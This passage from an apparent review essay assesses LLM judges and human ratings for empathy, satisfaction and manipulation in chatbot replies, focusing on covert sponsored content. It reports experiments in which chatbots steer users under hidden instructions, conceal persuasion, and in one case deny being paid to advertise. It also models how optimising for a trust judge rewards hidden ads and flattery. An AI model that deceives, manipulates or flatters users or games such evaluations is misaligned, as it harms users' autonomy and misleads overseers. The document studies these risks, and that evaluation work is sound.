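Averages over 1,000 conversations also hide how far off a judge can be on one reply. Badawi and colleagues report mean squared errors that imply a typical error of 1.1 to 1.2 points on empathy. Subtracting each judge's average inflation would still leave about 0.9 points, though some of that is noise in the clinicians' own ratings. The corresponding figure for informativeness is 0.9 to 1.0. So on a single reply, judges aren't obviously more accurate about informativeness than about empathy.

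*Practicing with Language Models Cultivates Human Empathic Communication* (2026) asked people to choose between pairs of conversations and used their choices to rank 150 conversations. The ranking correlated at 0.75 with a judge's empathy scores. But when two conversations were only one point apart on the judge's scale, people chose the higher-scored one 51% of the time, which is about chance.

*Persona-Guided LLM Agents for Task-Oriented Dialogue* (2026) had readers choose which of two dialogues the user would find more satisfying. Across 175 pairs, with two readers each, the judges Gemma 4 and GPT-5-mini agreed with readers 59.0% of the time on average (kappa 0.34), while readers agreed with each other only 47.4% of the time (kappa 0.19). Readers called a tie in 22% of their ratings, compared with 0.6% for Gemma 4 and 7.4% for GPT-5-mini. When the two judges agreed and the reader picked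 a side, the judges matched the reader 83% of the time. These results closely resemble those for ad placement, so the poor scores there were probably due more to the similarity of the replies than to the subject of advertising.

### Satisfied readers and satisfied users

*GAUGE* (Bodhwani, Tran and Wei, 2026) reports the strongest result for judges on satisfaction. Three people read 150 customer-service transcripts and rated satisfaction on a seven-point scale. The rank correlation between people was 0.85. The correlation with the human ratings was 0.85 for Claude Opus 4.8 and 0.83 for GPT-5.5. Both models are newer than most of the judges in this section, which may help explain their strong results.

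However, language models had played the customers, so the ratings could not be compared with a real customer's satisfaction. The ratings also did not indicate whether the chatbot had completed its task. It had failed in 57.5% of the conversations that the readers considered satisfying, and in 57.3% of all 150 conversations.

Bodhwani and colleagues also gave judges the more concrete job of checking whether the chatbot had resolved the task and followed company policy. These judges could see the task and the chatbot's actions in the company's systems. In a larger set of conversations, 40.2% failed, but only 20.0% of those the main judge accepted had failed. The figure was 32.7% for a judge that rated satisfaction without seeing the task or the actions. The two judges differed in both the question they answered and the evidence they saw, so it is unclear how much each difference helped.

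Real users' ratings are harder to predict. *Personalized Turn-Level User Conversation Satisfaction Benchmark* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) used 6,474 chatbot replies that 90 people in China had received while planning meals, gifts, trips or lessons. The people who received the replies had rated them from 1 to 5. Without information about the user, judges running on Qwen3-8B, a small model, had correlations of only 0.13 to 0.21 with these ratings. The correlation was 0.36 when a judge was given a summary of the user's ratings in other kinds of task and its scores were adjusted to that user's habits. GPT-5.4-mini reached 0.42 with the same method on a subset of 20 users.

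Reusing a score that the same user had given to a similar earlier reply produced a correlation of 0.33, so much of these judges' gain probably came from knowing how generous or demanding each person is. Each reply had only one user, so there is no agreement between people to compare with these figures. The closest equivalent would be to ask users to rate the same replies again a month later and compare the two sets of ratings.

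Giving judges information about the user doesn't always help. In *Language Models Don't Know What You Want* (2026), four judges had access to the same material as the users of a personalised research tool, including the users' papers, but predicted what the users would like no better than a rule that always gives the more common answer. The test was demanding because the researchers matched each disliked output with a liked one in a similar style.

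Asking a model directly about satisfaction may also be a mistake. In *LLM-Rubric* (2025), a model's direct ratings of overall satisfaction were further from people's ratings than a constant guess of the average. A system trained on human ratings to combine the model's answers to eight narrower questions had about half the error of the constant guess.

People who receive emotional support also judge it differently from experts. For some of the questions about feelings, Kumar and colleagues had ratings from the people who had shared their problems. Crowdworkers agreed with these recipients more (median kappa 0.33) than experts did (0.11). The researchers suspect this is because crowdworkers and recipients both rated generously. If generosity doesn't explain the agreement, a judge that closely follows experts could be a poor guide to what the recipient felt.

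Chi and colleagues found a similar gap. GPT-5.6 endorsed people's own accounts more often when asked to reply as a friend than as a therapist. Lay readers missed 40% of the endorsements that both experts marked, and rated the friend and therapist replies about equally helpful (2.87 and 2.78 out of 4). In *Invisible Impact of Empathy on Behavioral Change* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 237 conversations with versions of an exercise-coaching chatbot. Its scores showed differences in empathy that users seemed to struggle to notice.

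How much people agree with each other also varies between studies. In *AttuneBench* (2026), three people compared chatbot replies in the same emotional conversations, and kappa between any two of them ranged from −0.02 to 0.23. In *HEART* (2026), 15 people compared replies to 300 emotional-support dialogues without a rubric and reached a kappa of 0.67. One possible reason is that *HEART* included 16 models as well as human writers, so many pairs may have been easy to tell apart.

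The best figures on how well readers agree about trust come from Müller, Barroso Gstrein and colleagues (2026), in *Can Third-Party Annotators Reliably Evaluate Conversational Recommender Systems?*. They kept ratings from 117 crowdworkers, who scored 200 conversations about films on 18 qualities. Agreement, corrected for chance as in kappa, was 0.28 for satisfaction, 0.24 for trust and 0.15 for rapport. Averaging the scores of about five readers raised the estimated reliability of the trust score from 0.26 to 0.64. Readers' scores for trust, satisfaction and intention to buy were closely correlated, which Müller and colleagues attributed to a halo effect. The study did not test language-model judges, and both speakers in the conversations were people.

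### Relationships that outlast a transcript

A judge can do well on long conversations. Kumar and colleagues' judge reached its highest kappa, 0.86, on conversations with a median of 13 turns. Judging a relationship is harder, because much of it may have developed in other conversations.

*Artificial Authority*, a review of LLM judges in healthcare, describes a test by Li and colleagues (not the group that studied pop-up ads). Four models rated 859 text-therapy sessions for the working alliance, meaning how far counsellor and client agree on goals, cooperate on tasks and have an emotional bond. GPT-4 did best when it was given detailed guidelines and told to extract evidence first, and its ratings then had a correlation of about 0.50 with those of human experts. Detailed guidelines helped most with judging whether counsellor and client liked each other, an especially subtle item, on which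 they raised GPT-4's correlation by 76%. Better descriptions of what to look for can therefore make an inferred quality easier to judge.

The sessions came from 82 clients, about ten each, and the models rated each session separately. An evaluator could also give the judge a client's earlier sessions and check whether its ratings move closer to the client's own.

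## Counting manipulative cues and measuring effects on people

The usual automated test for manipulation, like the best ratings of therapy sessions, relies on detailed instructions to the judge. The judge receives a fixed list of manipulative cues, each with a definition, and marks which ones each reply contains. The result is normally a rate, such as the share of replies with at least one cue.

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, uses a list of eight cues: appeals to guilt, appeals to exaggerated or invented fears, false promises, false urgency or scarcity, pressure to conform, "othering and maligning" (blaming or disparaging an out-group), casting doubt on the user's perception, and casting doubt on the people and institutions around the user. A judge with this list would probably mark the TansyBox sentence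 for false urgency.

Akbulut and colleagues distinguish two kinds of harm. Process harm is the attempt to get around someone's reasoning, which they consider wrong even when it fails. Outcome harm occurs when the attempt changes what the person believes or does in a way that goes against their interests. A cook who reads the half-price offer and ignores it has suffered process harm at most, while one who pays for an unwanted meal kit may have suffered both. The distinction also matters in law, because Article 5 of the EU's AI Act prohibits manipulative techniques only if they cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm.

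A cue count can measure process harm at best, and it doesn't measure felt manipulation.

### How well judges recognise the cues

Kran, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) tested judges on a similar task in *DarkBench*. They wrote 660 prompts to provoke "dark patterns", design tricks that steer users against their own intentions, and sent them to 14 models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o then checked the 9,240 replies for six patterns. All of these models are now old.

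Three people also marked 1,680 examples. The table gives Cohen's kappa between each judge and the human labels.

| Pattern | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Gemini 1.5 Pro | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Producing harmful content | 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.96 |
| Posing as a person | 0.75 | 0.64 | 0.69 |
| Fostering friendship to keep the user | 0.62 | 0.72 | 0.66 |
| Changing the meaning of a text while rephrasing it | 0.56 | 0.46 | 0.42 |
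| Sycophancy | 0.57 | 0.27 | 0.73 |
| Favouring the developer's own products | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.44 |
| All patterns | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.71 |

The overall kappas look good, but agreement was lowest, on average, for favouring the developer's own products, the pattern closest to advertising. GPT-4o caught 90% of the cases that people had marked. However, the published agreement figures imply that people marked this pattern in about 14% of the examples and GPT-4o in about 32%, so roughly three in five of its flags were on replies that people had not marked. Claude 3.5 Sonnet flagged the pattern about as often as people did, but often in different replies, missing around 40% of the cases that people marked and flagging a similar number that they had not.

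The choice of judge also changes the headline figure. Kran and colleagues report that 48% of replies contained dark patterns, based on GPT-4o's judgements. Gemini 1.5 Pro found them in 43% of replies and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 32%. Gemini 1.5 Pro was also more lenient towards Google's models than the other two judges were when checking for favouritism.

The list left out false urgency and scarcity, on the grounds that chatbots rarely make time-limited offers. The omission was reasonable for the subscription chatbots Kran and colleagues had in mind, but it is a serious gap for sponsored replies. A judge using their list could pass the TansyBox sentence, because the list doesn't cover deadlines and the meal kit isn't the chatbot developer's own product.

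### An experiment with 10,101 people

To measure effects on people as well as cues, Akbulut and colleagues ran nine experiments, covering public policy, finance and health in the UK, the US and India. The chatbot was Gemini 3 Pro, which is no longer Google's newest model. Participants were randomly assigned to one of three groups:

- The card group read information cards that favoured one side of a question.
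- The covert-goal group talked to the chatbot for at least five turns. Its hidden instructions were to argue for one side without inventing facts or deceiving the participant.
- The cue group talked to a chatbot whose hidden instructions also told it to use specific manipulative cues.

Participants rated their view from 0 to 100 before and after. In the policy experiments, they rated their support for a proposal such as police use of live facial recognition. In finance, they divided an imaginary sum between a safe fund and a risky one, and in health they chose between two food supplements.

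The researchers counted a belief as strengthened if the person started neutral or on the side that the chatbot or cards favoured, then moved at least halfway to that end of the scale. They counted it as flipped if the person started on the opposite side and crossed the midpoint.

Participants could then act on their view with what they thought was real money, by donating part of their bonus to a campaign group, investing an extra payment in their chosen strategy, or giving up some of their bonus for a trial of the supplement. The groups, funds and supplements were fictitious, and the researchers explained this afterwards.

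The percentages below come from the published counts.

| Outcome | Cards | Covert goal | Covert goal and cues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy: belief strengthened | 47% | 55% | 56% |
| Policy: belief flipped | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Policy: donated | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| Finance: belief strengthened | 17% | 42% | 49% |
| Finance: belief flipped | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Finance: invested the extra payment | 52% | 60% | 62% |
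| Health: belief strengthened | 58% | 50% | 59% |
| Health: belief flipped | 46% | 41% | 55% |
| Health: gave up bonus for a trial | 10% | 10% | 11% |

Akbulut and colleagues report these effects as odds ratios relative to the cards, where 1 means no difference. The largest, for strengthened belief in finance, were 4.76 with cues and 3.53 without. The ratio of 4.76 corresponds to a rise from 17% to 49%, which is only about three times as many people. In health the ratios were 1.04 and 0.73, so the chatbot with only a covert goal did worse than the cards. Effects on spending were smaller, and only those in finance were statistically significant.

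The difference between the finance and health results may come as much from the cards as from the chatbot. The health cards, which looked like reviews from a focus group, were far more persuasive than the finance cards. Participants also found the health chatbot less knowledgeable and more repetitive, which the researchers suggest may be due to its safety training on health topics.

Indian participants also differed significantly from those in the UK or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons. For example, they were more willing to commit money in the policy and health experiments, although fewer of them strengthened their beliefs. But these comparisons pool all three experimental groups, including people who only read cards, so they don't show whether Indian users are more or less susceptible to a chatbot. The differences may reflect general habits in answering surveys or giving up a bonus.

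### Whether more cues meant more success

The researchers had validated the judge only on policy, so they used it to count cues only in the policy conversations. It found at least one cue in 30.3% of replies in the cue group and 8.8% in the covert-goal group. The most common cues were appeals to fear, othering, and appeals to guilt.

More than tripling the cue rate made little difference to the outcomes. Belief strengthened in 56% of the cue group and 55% of the covert-goal group, and 15% of each group donated. No difference between the two groups in the policy experiments was statistically significant. A modest effect is still possible, since the margin of error is about 5 percentage points for strengthened beliefs and 6 for flipped ones, and the small differences all favour the cue group.

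In finance and health, telling the chatbot to use cues did help on some measures, raising the share of strengthened beliefs in finance from 42% to 49% and the share of flipped beliefs in health from 41% to 55%. Without cue counts for those conversations, it is unclear whether the cues were responsible. Akbulut and colleagues conclude that cue frequency is "not consistently predictive" of success, which fairly describes their results, but the results don't show that cues never work.

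An earlier experiment supports them. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (2025), people made financial and emotional decisions with help from a chatbot. A chatbot with only a hidden objective steered people towards harmful options about as well as one that also had a set of psychological strategies. The differences were at most 0.06 in Cohen's h, a measure of the gap between two proportions for which 0.2 is conventionally considered small. The chatbot with strategies also used pleasant ones, such as charm, more often than guilt trips. Neither charm nor flattery is among the eight cues that Akbulut and colleagues counted.

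Another problem with a total count is that it adds together cues that may have opposite effects. In the policy conversations, participants were less likely to move towards the chatbot's position when it had appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely when it had disparaged an out-group or cast doubt on the user's surroundings.

These links between single cues and outcomes are tentative. The researchers did not correct for the number of correlations they tested, and they revised the results after finding an error in their data filtering. It is also unclear whether the cues cause the outcomes, because a chatbot might resort to fear or guilt when a user is already resisting.

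The cue count was also a poor guide to how participants felt. In the policy experiments, participants rated how balanced the chatbot was at an average of 3.70 out of 5 in the covert-goal group and 3.50 in the cue group. They rated its helpfulness almost identically, at 4.25 and 4.24. The questionnaire did not ask directly whether the chatbot was manipulative, so it might have missed some suspicion, but most participants evidently kept a favorable view of a chatbot that used a cue in nearly a third of its replies.

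### How far to trust the count

These comparisons depend on the judge marking cues correctly. On clear examples labelled by university experts, the judge was 94.8% accurate. Akbulut and colleagues then tested it on a harder set of replies that an earlier version of the judge had flagged. Two people labelled each reply, and the judge's accuracy against their labels was only 57.3%. When it marked a cue, the human labels agreed about 70% of the time.

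The harder set contains many borderline cases, so 57.3% understates the judge's accuracy on ordinary replies. The 70% may be fairly realistic, though, because in normal use a judge has also picked out the flagged replies as suspicious.

Experts also reviewed a small number of the harder cases. Their agreement on Krippendorff's alpha, a measure similar to kappa, was 0.15 with the judge and −0.046 with the lay raters. Akbulut and colleagues take this as a sign that the judge captured a more stable idea of manipulation than the lay raters did. But 0.15 is close to chance, and a simpler explanation is that nobody agreed much about the harder cases.

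There is better evidence that the judge doesn't flag replies indiscriminately. When Gemini 3 Pro talked to simulated users and was instructed only to help them decide, the judge flagged 1.9% of its replies. The difference between 30.3% and 8.8% is therefore probably real, even if neither figure is exact.

The simulated conversations also show why such rates may not carry over to real use. With simulated users, the judge found cues in 64.5% of replies when the chatbot had instructions to use them and in 22.3% when it had only a covert goal, both more than double the rates for real participants. Simulated users may behave differently from people, and the researchers could give the chatbot more aggressive instructions when no real person would see the replies.

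### Predicting how far beliefs move

If cue counts don't predict influence, a judge might do better by predicting the change in belief directly. Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues tested both approaches on the same conversations in *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026). They had 1,035 people in the US and UK ask GPT-4o for advice on everyday questions, such as whether to start investing. GPT-4o had a harmful hidden incentive in some conversations, a benign one in others, and none in the rest. People rated a related statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, and their ratings moved up or down by an average of 15.7 points.

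The researchers first used GPT-4o to apply nine measures from earlier work on manipulation and persuasion. Eight had correlations between −0.05 and 0.04 with the size of the belief change. The ninth, a rating of overall persuasiveness from 1 to 5, had a correlation of 0.14, which is still very weak.

This was a hard test for a manipulation detector because it treated someone who recoiled from a pushy chatbot the same as someone who gave in, and because honest advice can change beliefs too. A detector could recognise every manipulative conversation and still correlate weakly with the amount of belief change. Shen and colleagues accept that the detectors may be good at classifying language, which is their intended job.

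Next, four models predicted each person's final rating from the conversation and the initial rating. The table compares the predicted and actual changes.

| Model | Correlation with actual change | Average error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.46 | 14.3 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.44 | 16.6 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.41 | 15.9 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 0.38 | 15.6 |

The models' correlations are much higher than the detectors', but their average errors are less impressive. Beliefs moved by 15.7 points on average, so predicting no change for every participant would have given an average error of 15.7. Only GPT-4o's error was clearly lower. All four models did slightly better than the no-change prediction on a measure that gives large errors more weight, so their predictions reflected some information from the conversations. The initial rating may also explain part of the correlations, since a person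 who starts at 95 has much more room to move down than up.

Adding the participants' demographics, personality scores and values made little difference, except for DeepSeek V3.1, whose correlation rose to 0.42. All four models are older, and newer ones might predict better.

### A validation with about 18 conversations

Shen and colleagues also checked how well people and a judge agreed about manipulation. Two trained annotators rated 17 conversations from 1 to 5 for how manipulative the chatbot was. They agreed exactly on six, and their alpha, which gives partial credit for close scores, was 0.61. When they labelled the tactic used in each of 98 single turns, alpha was 0.47.

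An LLM judge given the same instructions had a correlation of 0.57 with the human ratings. The paper doesn't state how many conversations or which rating this figure is based on, but the reported p-value of 0.013 implies about 18 conversations. With a sample that small, the 95% confidence interval for the correlation runs from roughly 0.1 to 0.8, so the judge's agreement with people could be anywhere from very weak to strong.

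Even a true correlation of 0.57 could come from the easy distinction between chatbots with a hidden incentive and those without one, since the sample included both. When people rated how strongly each chatbot pursued such an incentive, the average was 4.54 for chatbots that had one and 1.42 for those that didn't. The judge's averages also differed, at 2.17 and 1.17, but it rated most of the chatbots with a hidden incentive as barely pursuing it.

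A larger validation could use people's own reports of whether a reply had changed their mind. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026) sets up such a test with posts and replies that have human labels for whether the reply changed the poster's view. The model predicts the label either as an outside observer or while playing the poster. The test separately counts how often the model accepts an ineffective argument and how often it rejects an effective one. For advertising, these counts would show whether a judge tends to overestimate or underestimate how persuasive sales pitches are.

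### Showing people the labels

Labels could be useful even if they don't predict influence, because users who see them might resist it. The interface that Smith and colleagues tested did help people resist. The average shift towards the chatbot's hidden objective was 3.3 points with the labels and 15.3 without. Trust in the chatbot's good intentions was 3.51 with the labels and 5.02 without, on a seven-point scale. The labels affected whether people planned to follow the advice less than they affected trust, and they made no difference to how confident people were in their final beliefs.

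Before writing each reply, the chatbot (Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite) chose a tactic and a hidden incentive, and the interface displayed that plan as the labels. No judge read the replies to produce them, so this result does not show that automatic detection works. Smith and colleagues chose this design to test the effect of disclosure separately from the accuracy of a detector.

They had also tried a detector and abandoned it. Two of the researchers labelled 100 replies, and their agreement with each other had kappas of 0.35 to 0.49. An LLM classifier's agreement with them was 0.01 to 0.11, barely above chance. A company that wanted to label another company's chatbot would have no access to the chatbot's plan and would need a much better classifier.

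It is also unclear how much the cue labels contributed, because the interface revealed the hidden incentive too and interrupted the conversation with a warning that the chatbot could be manipulative. Either might have been enough to make people wary. Every participant talked to a manipulative chatbot, so the results don't show whether mistaken labels would make people distrust an honest one. That would be a serious risk with a classifier as weak as the one in the pilot.

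### The case for counting attempts

Akbulut and colleagues give two reasons for measuring manipulative behaviour before a model's release. First, developers can observe the behaviour in advance, and an attempt to manipulate can be wrong even if it fails. Second, cue counts might predict harmful outcomes, which would let developers use them to estimate a model's effect on people. The researchers' own results weaken only the second reason.

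Kowal, Timm and Godbout (2025), in *It's the Thought that Counts*, also argue for measuring attempts. They point out that tests of persuasive success don't measure whether a model will try to persuade at all. In their evaluation, one model tries to persuade another that plays the user, and a judge marks each attempt. Many models frequently tried to persuade the simulated user on harmful topics, including incitement to violence. A developer would want to know this even if the simulated user never changed its answer.

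The main objection to counting manipulative cues is that whether manipulation succeeds depends on both the chatbot and the person. Akbulut and colleagues raise this objection to benchmarks, which involve no real person whose mind could change. It seems decisive against using a cue count to estimate influence, but much weaker against using one to count attempts, because attempted manipulation, like attempted fraud, is wrong even when the intended victim sees through it.

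A harder problem for cue counting is that a judge often can't recognise an attempt at manipulation from the text. A warning counts here as an appeal to fear only if it exaggerates the danger, and a promise is false only if it is unlikely to come true. The text may not reveal the chatbot's purpose either. In the covert-goal group, the judge found no cue in more than 90% of replies, although every reply came from a chatbot with a concealed aim, which is enough for manipulation as Smith and colleagues define it.

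A developer can partly solve this by giving the judge the chatbot's hidden instructions and the facts about the product. For the TansyBox reply, those would include the sponsorship deal and the discount's real end date. The judge's prompt would have to make clear that the user saw none of this, or the judge might count the hidden instructions as disclosure, as happened in the travel experiment.

A high cue rate is a good reason to examine a chatbot before release, but a low rate is weak evidence that the chatbot is safe. If a developer trained a chatbot to avoid the eight listed cues, its count would fall, but the policy results suggest that the chatbot might still change nearly as many minds as before.

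Measuring outcomes also has a weakness, because a change of belief isn't necessarily a harm. Some participants in the policy experiments may have heard a good argument, which is why Akbulut and colleagues call their measure "persuasive efficacy" and avoid the word "manipulative". To establish outcome harm, researchers also need to know what would have been better for the person, as they can in shopping experiments where the sponsored product is worse or more expensive than an alternative. For TansyBox, a company could show the offer to a random half of the people who ask for a recipe, then compare how many in each half order a kit and how many of the buyers later regret it.

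## Influence that people do not notice

Comparing orders from people who saw the TansyBox offer with orders from people who didn't would pick up customers who were swayed without realising it, whom a rating would miss. Evaluators usually check a language-model judge against human ratings. This assumes that people can report how a reply affected them, but experiments with sponsored replies suggest that they often can't.

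### A chatbot with hidden ads

Tang and colleagues told their 179 participants that the study was about a chatbot's personality. Each person used the chatbot for three set tasks, such as planning a weekend away or drafting a cover letter, then for a task of their own, and then freely for three minutes. Of the six groups of about 30, two saw no ads, two saw unlabelled ads, and two saw ads with a small blue "Sponsored" link at the bottom right of the reply. In each pair, one group used GPT-4o and the other GPT-3.5, both long superseded. The ad system built a profile of the user from the chat and instructed the chatbot to mention a product "subtly and smoothly". Products came up about eight times per conversation.

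The paper's introduction reports that 49% of participants noticed no ads even with a disclosure. This seems to be the share who missed the label, since 29 of the 60 or so people in the labelled groups neither noticed nor clicked it. *Ads That Talk Back* (Tang, Sun and colleagues), a later presentation of the same study, reports that 51.7% noticed the label. In the four groups with ads, 67% to 88% of people noticed products or brands in the replies, but fewer recognised them as advertising. One participant saw Coursera and LinkedIn mentioned and assumed the chatbot had picked them because they were popular and trustworthy.

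The GPT-4o chatbot with unlabelled ads, which people rated above the ad-free one, also outscored the version with labelled ads on every quality in the questionnaire. The labelled version still scored higher than the ad-free one on helpfulness and credibility. The evidence for these differences is weak because the groups were small and people often answered questions meant to measure the same quality inconsistently. Cronbach's alpha, which measures how consistently people answer a set of related questions, was 0.32 for convincingness and 0.42 for neutrality, where 0.7 is a common minimum. When people explained in their own words whether they trusted the chatbot, their answers did not differ significantly between the six groups. Their feelings about the products did differ, and were most favourable in the group that used GPT-4o with unlabelled ads.

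Some people felt very differently once they knew about the ads. A few who noticed the label "actually felt angered and felt tricked". One had asked the chatbot whether someone was paying it to advertise, and it had said no. Another found that the chatbot had promoted the design tool Canva in their cover letter, in a description of their hobbies. Across all six groups, 26 people named manipulation as a drawback of chatbot advertising. A questionnaire that ended before mentioning ads would have recorded much less of this.

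The study relied on people's own accounts of how the chatbot influenced them. Only seven participants clicked on any link, so the study provides little evidence about what the ads made people do.

### Choosing a book

Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, measured choice directly by having 2,012 regular e-book readers in the US each pick one book from a catalogue of 5,495 Kindle titles. The readers expected to receive the book they picked. The software showed them books and randomly marked a fifth of these as sponsored, so a reader unaffected by the promotion would pick a sponsored book about 20% of the time.

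One group used an ordinary search page with the sponsored books at the top. The other four groups used a chatbot running on one of five models: Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2, DeepSeek v3.2, Qwen3 235b or Gemini 3 Pro. In one chat group, the chatbot showed sponsored books first but described every book neutrally. In the other three, it had instructions to persuade people to choose the sponsored books. One of these three groups also saw a warning and "Sponsored" labels, and in another the chatbot also had instructions to hide what it was doing.

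| Condition | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score | Change in share keeping the book once told (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% | −1.2 |
| Chat, sponsored books first | 26.8% | 3.6% | −3.2 |
| Chat with persuasion | 61.2% | 17.9% | about −5 |
| Chat with persuasion, warning and labels | 55.5% | 35.1% | −5.0 |
| Chat with concealed persuasion | 40.7% | 9.5% | about −5 |

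Afterwards, people reported whether they had noticed any bias and, if so, which books the system had favoured. Each person's detection score is the share of the books they named that really were sponsored, or zero if they noticed no bias. In the persuasion group, only 22.3% of people reported bias, but they were usually right, as about 80% of the books they named were sponsored. The group's average score was therefore 17.9%.

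Moving from search to chat made no significant difference to people's choices by itself, but instructing the chatbot to persuade did. The five models did not differ significantly in how well they carried out that instruction. People knew that the chatbot had recommended their book, but most did not notice that it favoured some books for reasons unrelated to them as readers.

The warning and labels lowered the share choosing a sponsored book by 5.7 points, which was not statistically significant. The margin of error is about 7 points, so the true effect could be a reduction of 12 points or none. The comparison is also not strictly randomised, because the labelled and concealed groups took part in February 2026 and the others in January. Still, more than half of the people shown the warning and labels chose a sponsored book.

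The detection score was only 35.1%, even though the sponsored books were labelled. Salvi and colleagues suggest that people saw the labels without connecting them to the chatbot's bias. Some may have thought that an openly sponsored recommendation didn't count as bias, in which case the score understates what they knew.

Concealment made the persuasion harder to notice but also weaker. The share of people who reported bias fell from 22.3% to 14.6%, and the share who chose a sponsored book fell from 41 percentage points above chance to 21. The result without concealment may be more worrying, since 78% of people in that condition reported no bias even though the chatbot was openly pushing certain books.

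The stakes were low. When people could swap their book for $1, only 30% to 39% kept it, with no significant differences between the groups. Their choice of book was probably easier to influence than the choice of a laptop or a loan would be.

### Trusted advice that changed little

Ratings can also suggest influence where there is none. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) asked people how they would split a £97 lottery prize between themselves and the Against Malaria Foundation. (This is not the Maier who re-ran the travel experiment.) The lottery was real, and the researchers had promised to carry out the winner's decision. Before deciding, people discussed the split with ChatGPT-5.5, with another participant, or with no one. Nobody was deceived about whom they were talking to.

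| | ChatGPT-5.5 | Another person | No advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trustworthiness of adviser (1 to 7) | 5.64 | 4.35 | – |
| "How convincing was the advice?" | 5.01 | 3.45 | – |
| "This advisor tried to manipulate me" | 1.41 | 1.58 | – |
| Average donation | £25.8 | £28.3 | £30.4 |

People found the chatbot much more trustworthy and convincing, but donations did not differ significantly. An evaluator who took "convincing" as a sign of influence would have expected a large effect on donations.

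The likely reason is that the two kinds of adviser recommended much the same thing. The chatbot had no instructions to steer anyone, and when it suggested an amount, the average was £36.7, compared with £35.9 for human advisers. The study therefore shows that people can rate advice highly without changing what they do, but it doesn't show that a trusted chatbot would fail to influence people if it tried. A modest effect also remains possible, because the interval for the difference between the chatbot group and the group without advice runs from about £10 less to £1 more.

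When the researchers asked the model directly how it would split the money, it gave the whole £97 to charity in all 20 attempts. In conversation, it moved towards what the user already had in mind. Testing only the model's own opinion would therefore have been a very poor guide to the advice it gave.

### Feeling steered and being steered

Whether a person felt steered and whether the reply changed their choice are separate facts, which gives four cases.

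| | Choice changed | Choice unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| **Felt steered** | Someone notices the chatbot's sales pitch and is persuaded by it anyway | Someone complains about the pitch and ignores it |
| **Did not feel steered** | Someone picks a sponsored book because of the pitch and reports no bias | Someone trusts the adviser and donates what they had planned |

People can think a reply contains advertising even when it has no sponsor. AdExchanger's *Can AI Chatbots Run Ads Without Losing Consumer Trust* reports that, after a strong consumer backlash, ChatGPT dropped some unpaid promotional content that looked like ads.

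The available measures each detect part of the table:

- **A participant rating** separates the top row from the bottom row, provided that the questionnaire asks about steering. It can't separate the columns, because people in the bottom left cell give the same answers as people in the bottom right.
- **A reader rating** is an outsider's estimate of the row. Readers who know that they are looking for an ad will put some replies in the top row that ordinary users would put in the bottom one.
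- **A judge** also estimates the row from outside. If it has the list of sponsors, it can recognise an attempt to steer as well, but an attempt can end in any of the four cells.
- **A behavioural experiment** separates the columns, though only for groups. The book experiment shows that the pitch changed the choices of about 41 people in 100, but not which 41. Without a questionnaire, it can't separate the rows.

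Combining an experiment with a participant rating gives a minimum for the bottom left cell, the people influenced without noticing:

unnoticed influence ≥ (share choosing a sponsored book − share who would have anyway) − share who noticed bias

For the persuasion group, the minimum is (61.2 − 20) − 22.3, or about 19%, if everyone who noticed the bias was also swayed by it. The figure would be 41% if none of them were swayed and the pitch put nobody off a sponsored book. For concealed persuasion, the range is 6% to 21%. Each minimum has a margin of error of about 6 points, so the minimum for concealed persuasion is barely above zero. The minimum for ordinary persuasion is well above zero, so a sizeable share of these readers were influenced but would have reported on any questionnaire that they had noticed nothing.

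### How an accurate judge can reward concealment

Suppose a company will put the TansyBox promotion into its recipes in some form and wants users to trust the replies. It has a judge that perfectly predicts the average trust rating of users who haven't been told about the deal. Suppose also that people who notice no promotion rate the reply 5.5 out of 7, and people who notice one rate it 3.5. The predicted rating is then

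average trust = 5.5 − 2 × share who notice

| Version | Share who notice (invented) | Average trust |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled | 50% | 4.5 |
| Unlabelled, obvious | 20% | 5.1 |
| Unlabelled, blended into the recipe | 10% | 5.3 |

The judge correctly gives the blended version the highest score, and the company uses it. This can happen without anyone at the company wanting to deceive users, since the company only has to try several wordings and keep the one that scores best. Making the judge more accurate doesn't help, because its predictions are already right. A cruder judge that marked down every paid promotion, whether or not users noticed it, would have protected the user better.

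In this example, removing the promotion would raise the score to 5.5, so hiding the ad gives the best score only among replies that carry one. In real ratings, a reply with a hidden ad could even outscore an ad-free reply, because some of Tang and colleagues' participants mistook advertising links for references.

No study here used such a judge to train or select a chatbot, so the company's choice is a prediction. But there is some evidence for each step before it. Tang and colleagues' label lowered the ratings of the GPT-4o chatbot, and concealment reduced reports of bias in the book experiment. When the ads in *LLMAdBench* were unlabelled, readers' trust ratings were highest for the position where the ads were hardest to notice.

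Flattery could raise the score in a similar way. In the advice study, people who thought an adviser agreed with them were less likely to think it was trying to manipulate them, with a correlation of about −0.4 for both chatbots and humans. The researchers counted 87% of the chatbot advisers as affirming the person's plan, compared with 47% of the human ones. If agreement causes lower ratings of manipulation, a chatbot tuned to avoid felt manipulation would learn to agree with people more, without necessarily leaving them freer to decide.

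Collecting ratings twice, before and after people learn about the sponsorship, could reduce the problem. A reply whose score depends on concealment should score lower the second time. The wording of the explanation would matter, though. When Salvi and colleagues told people about the whole experiment, the share keeping their book fell by 5 percentage points even in the group that had seen labels throughout. A company could also require disclosure however high a reply's trust score is, and a judge or a simple program could check for it.

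### What software can count

It is much easier to establish whether a reply contains a promotion, and which product it recommends, than how a user feels. Software can check this in far more replies than a human panel could, and it can detect promotions that users do not notice.

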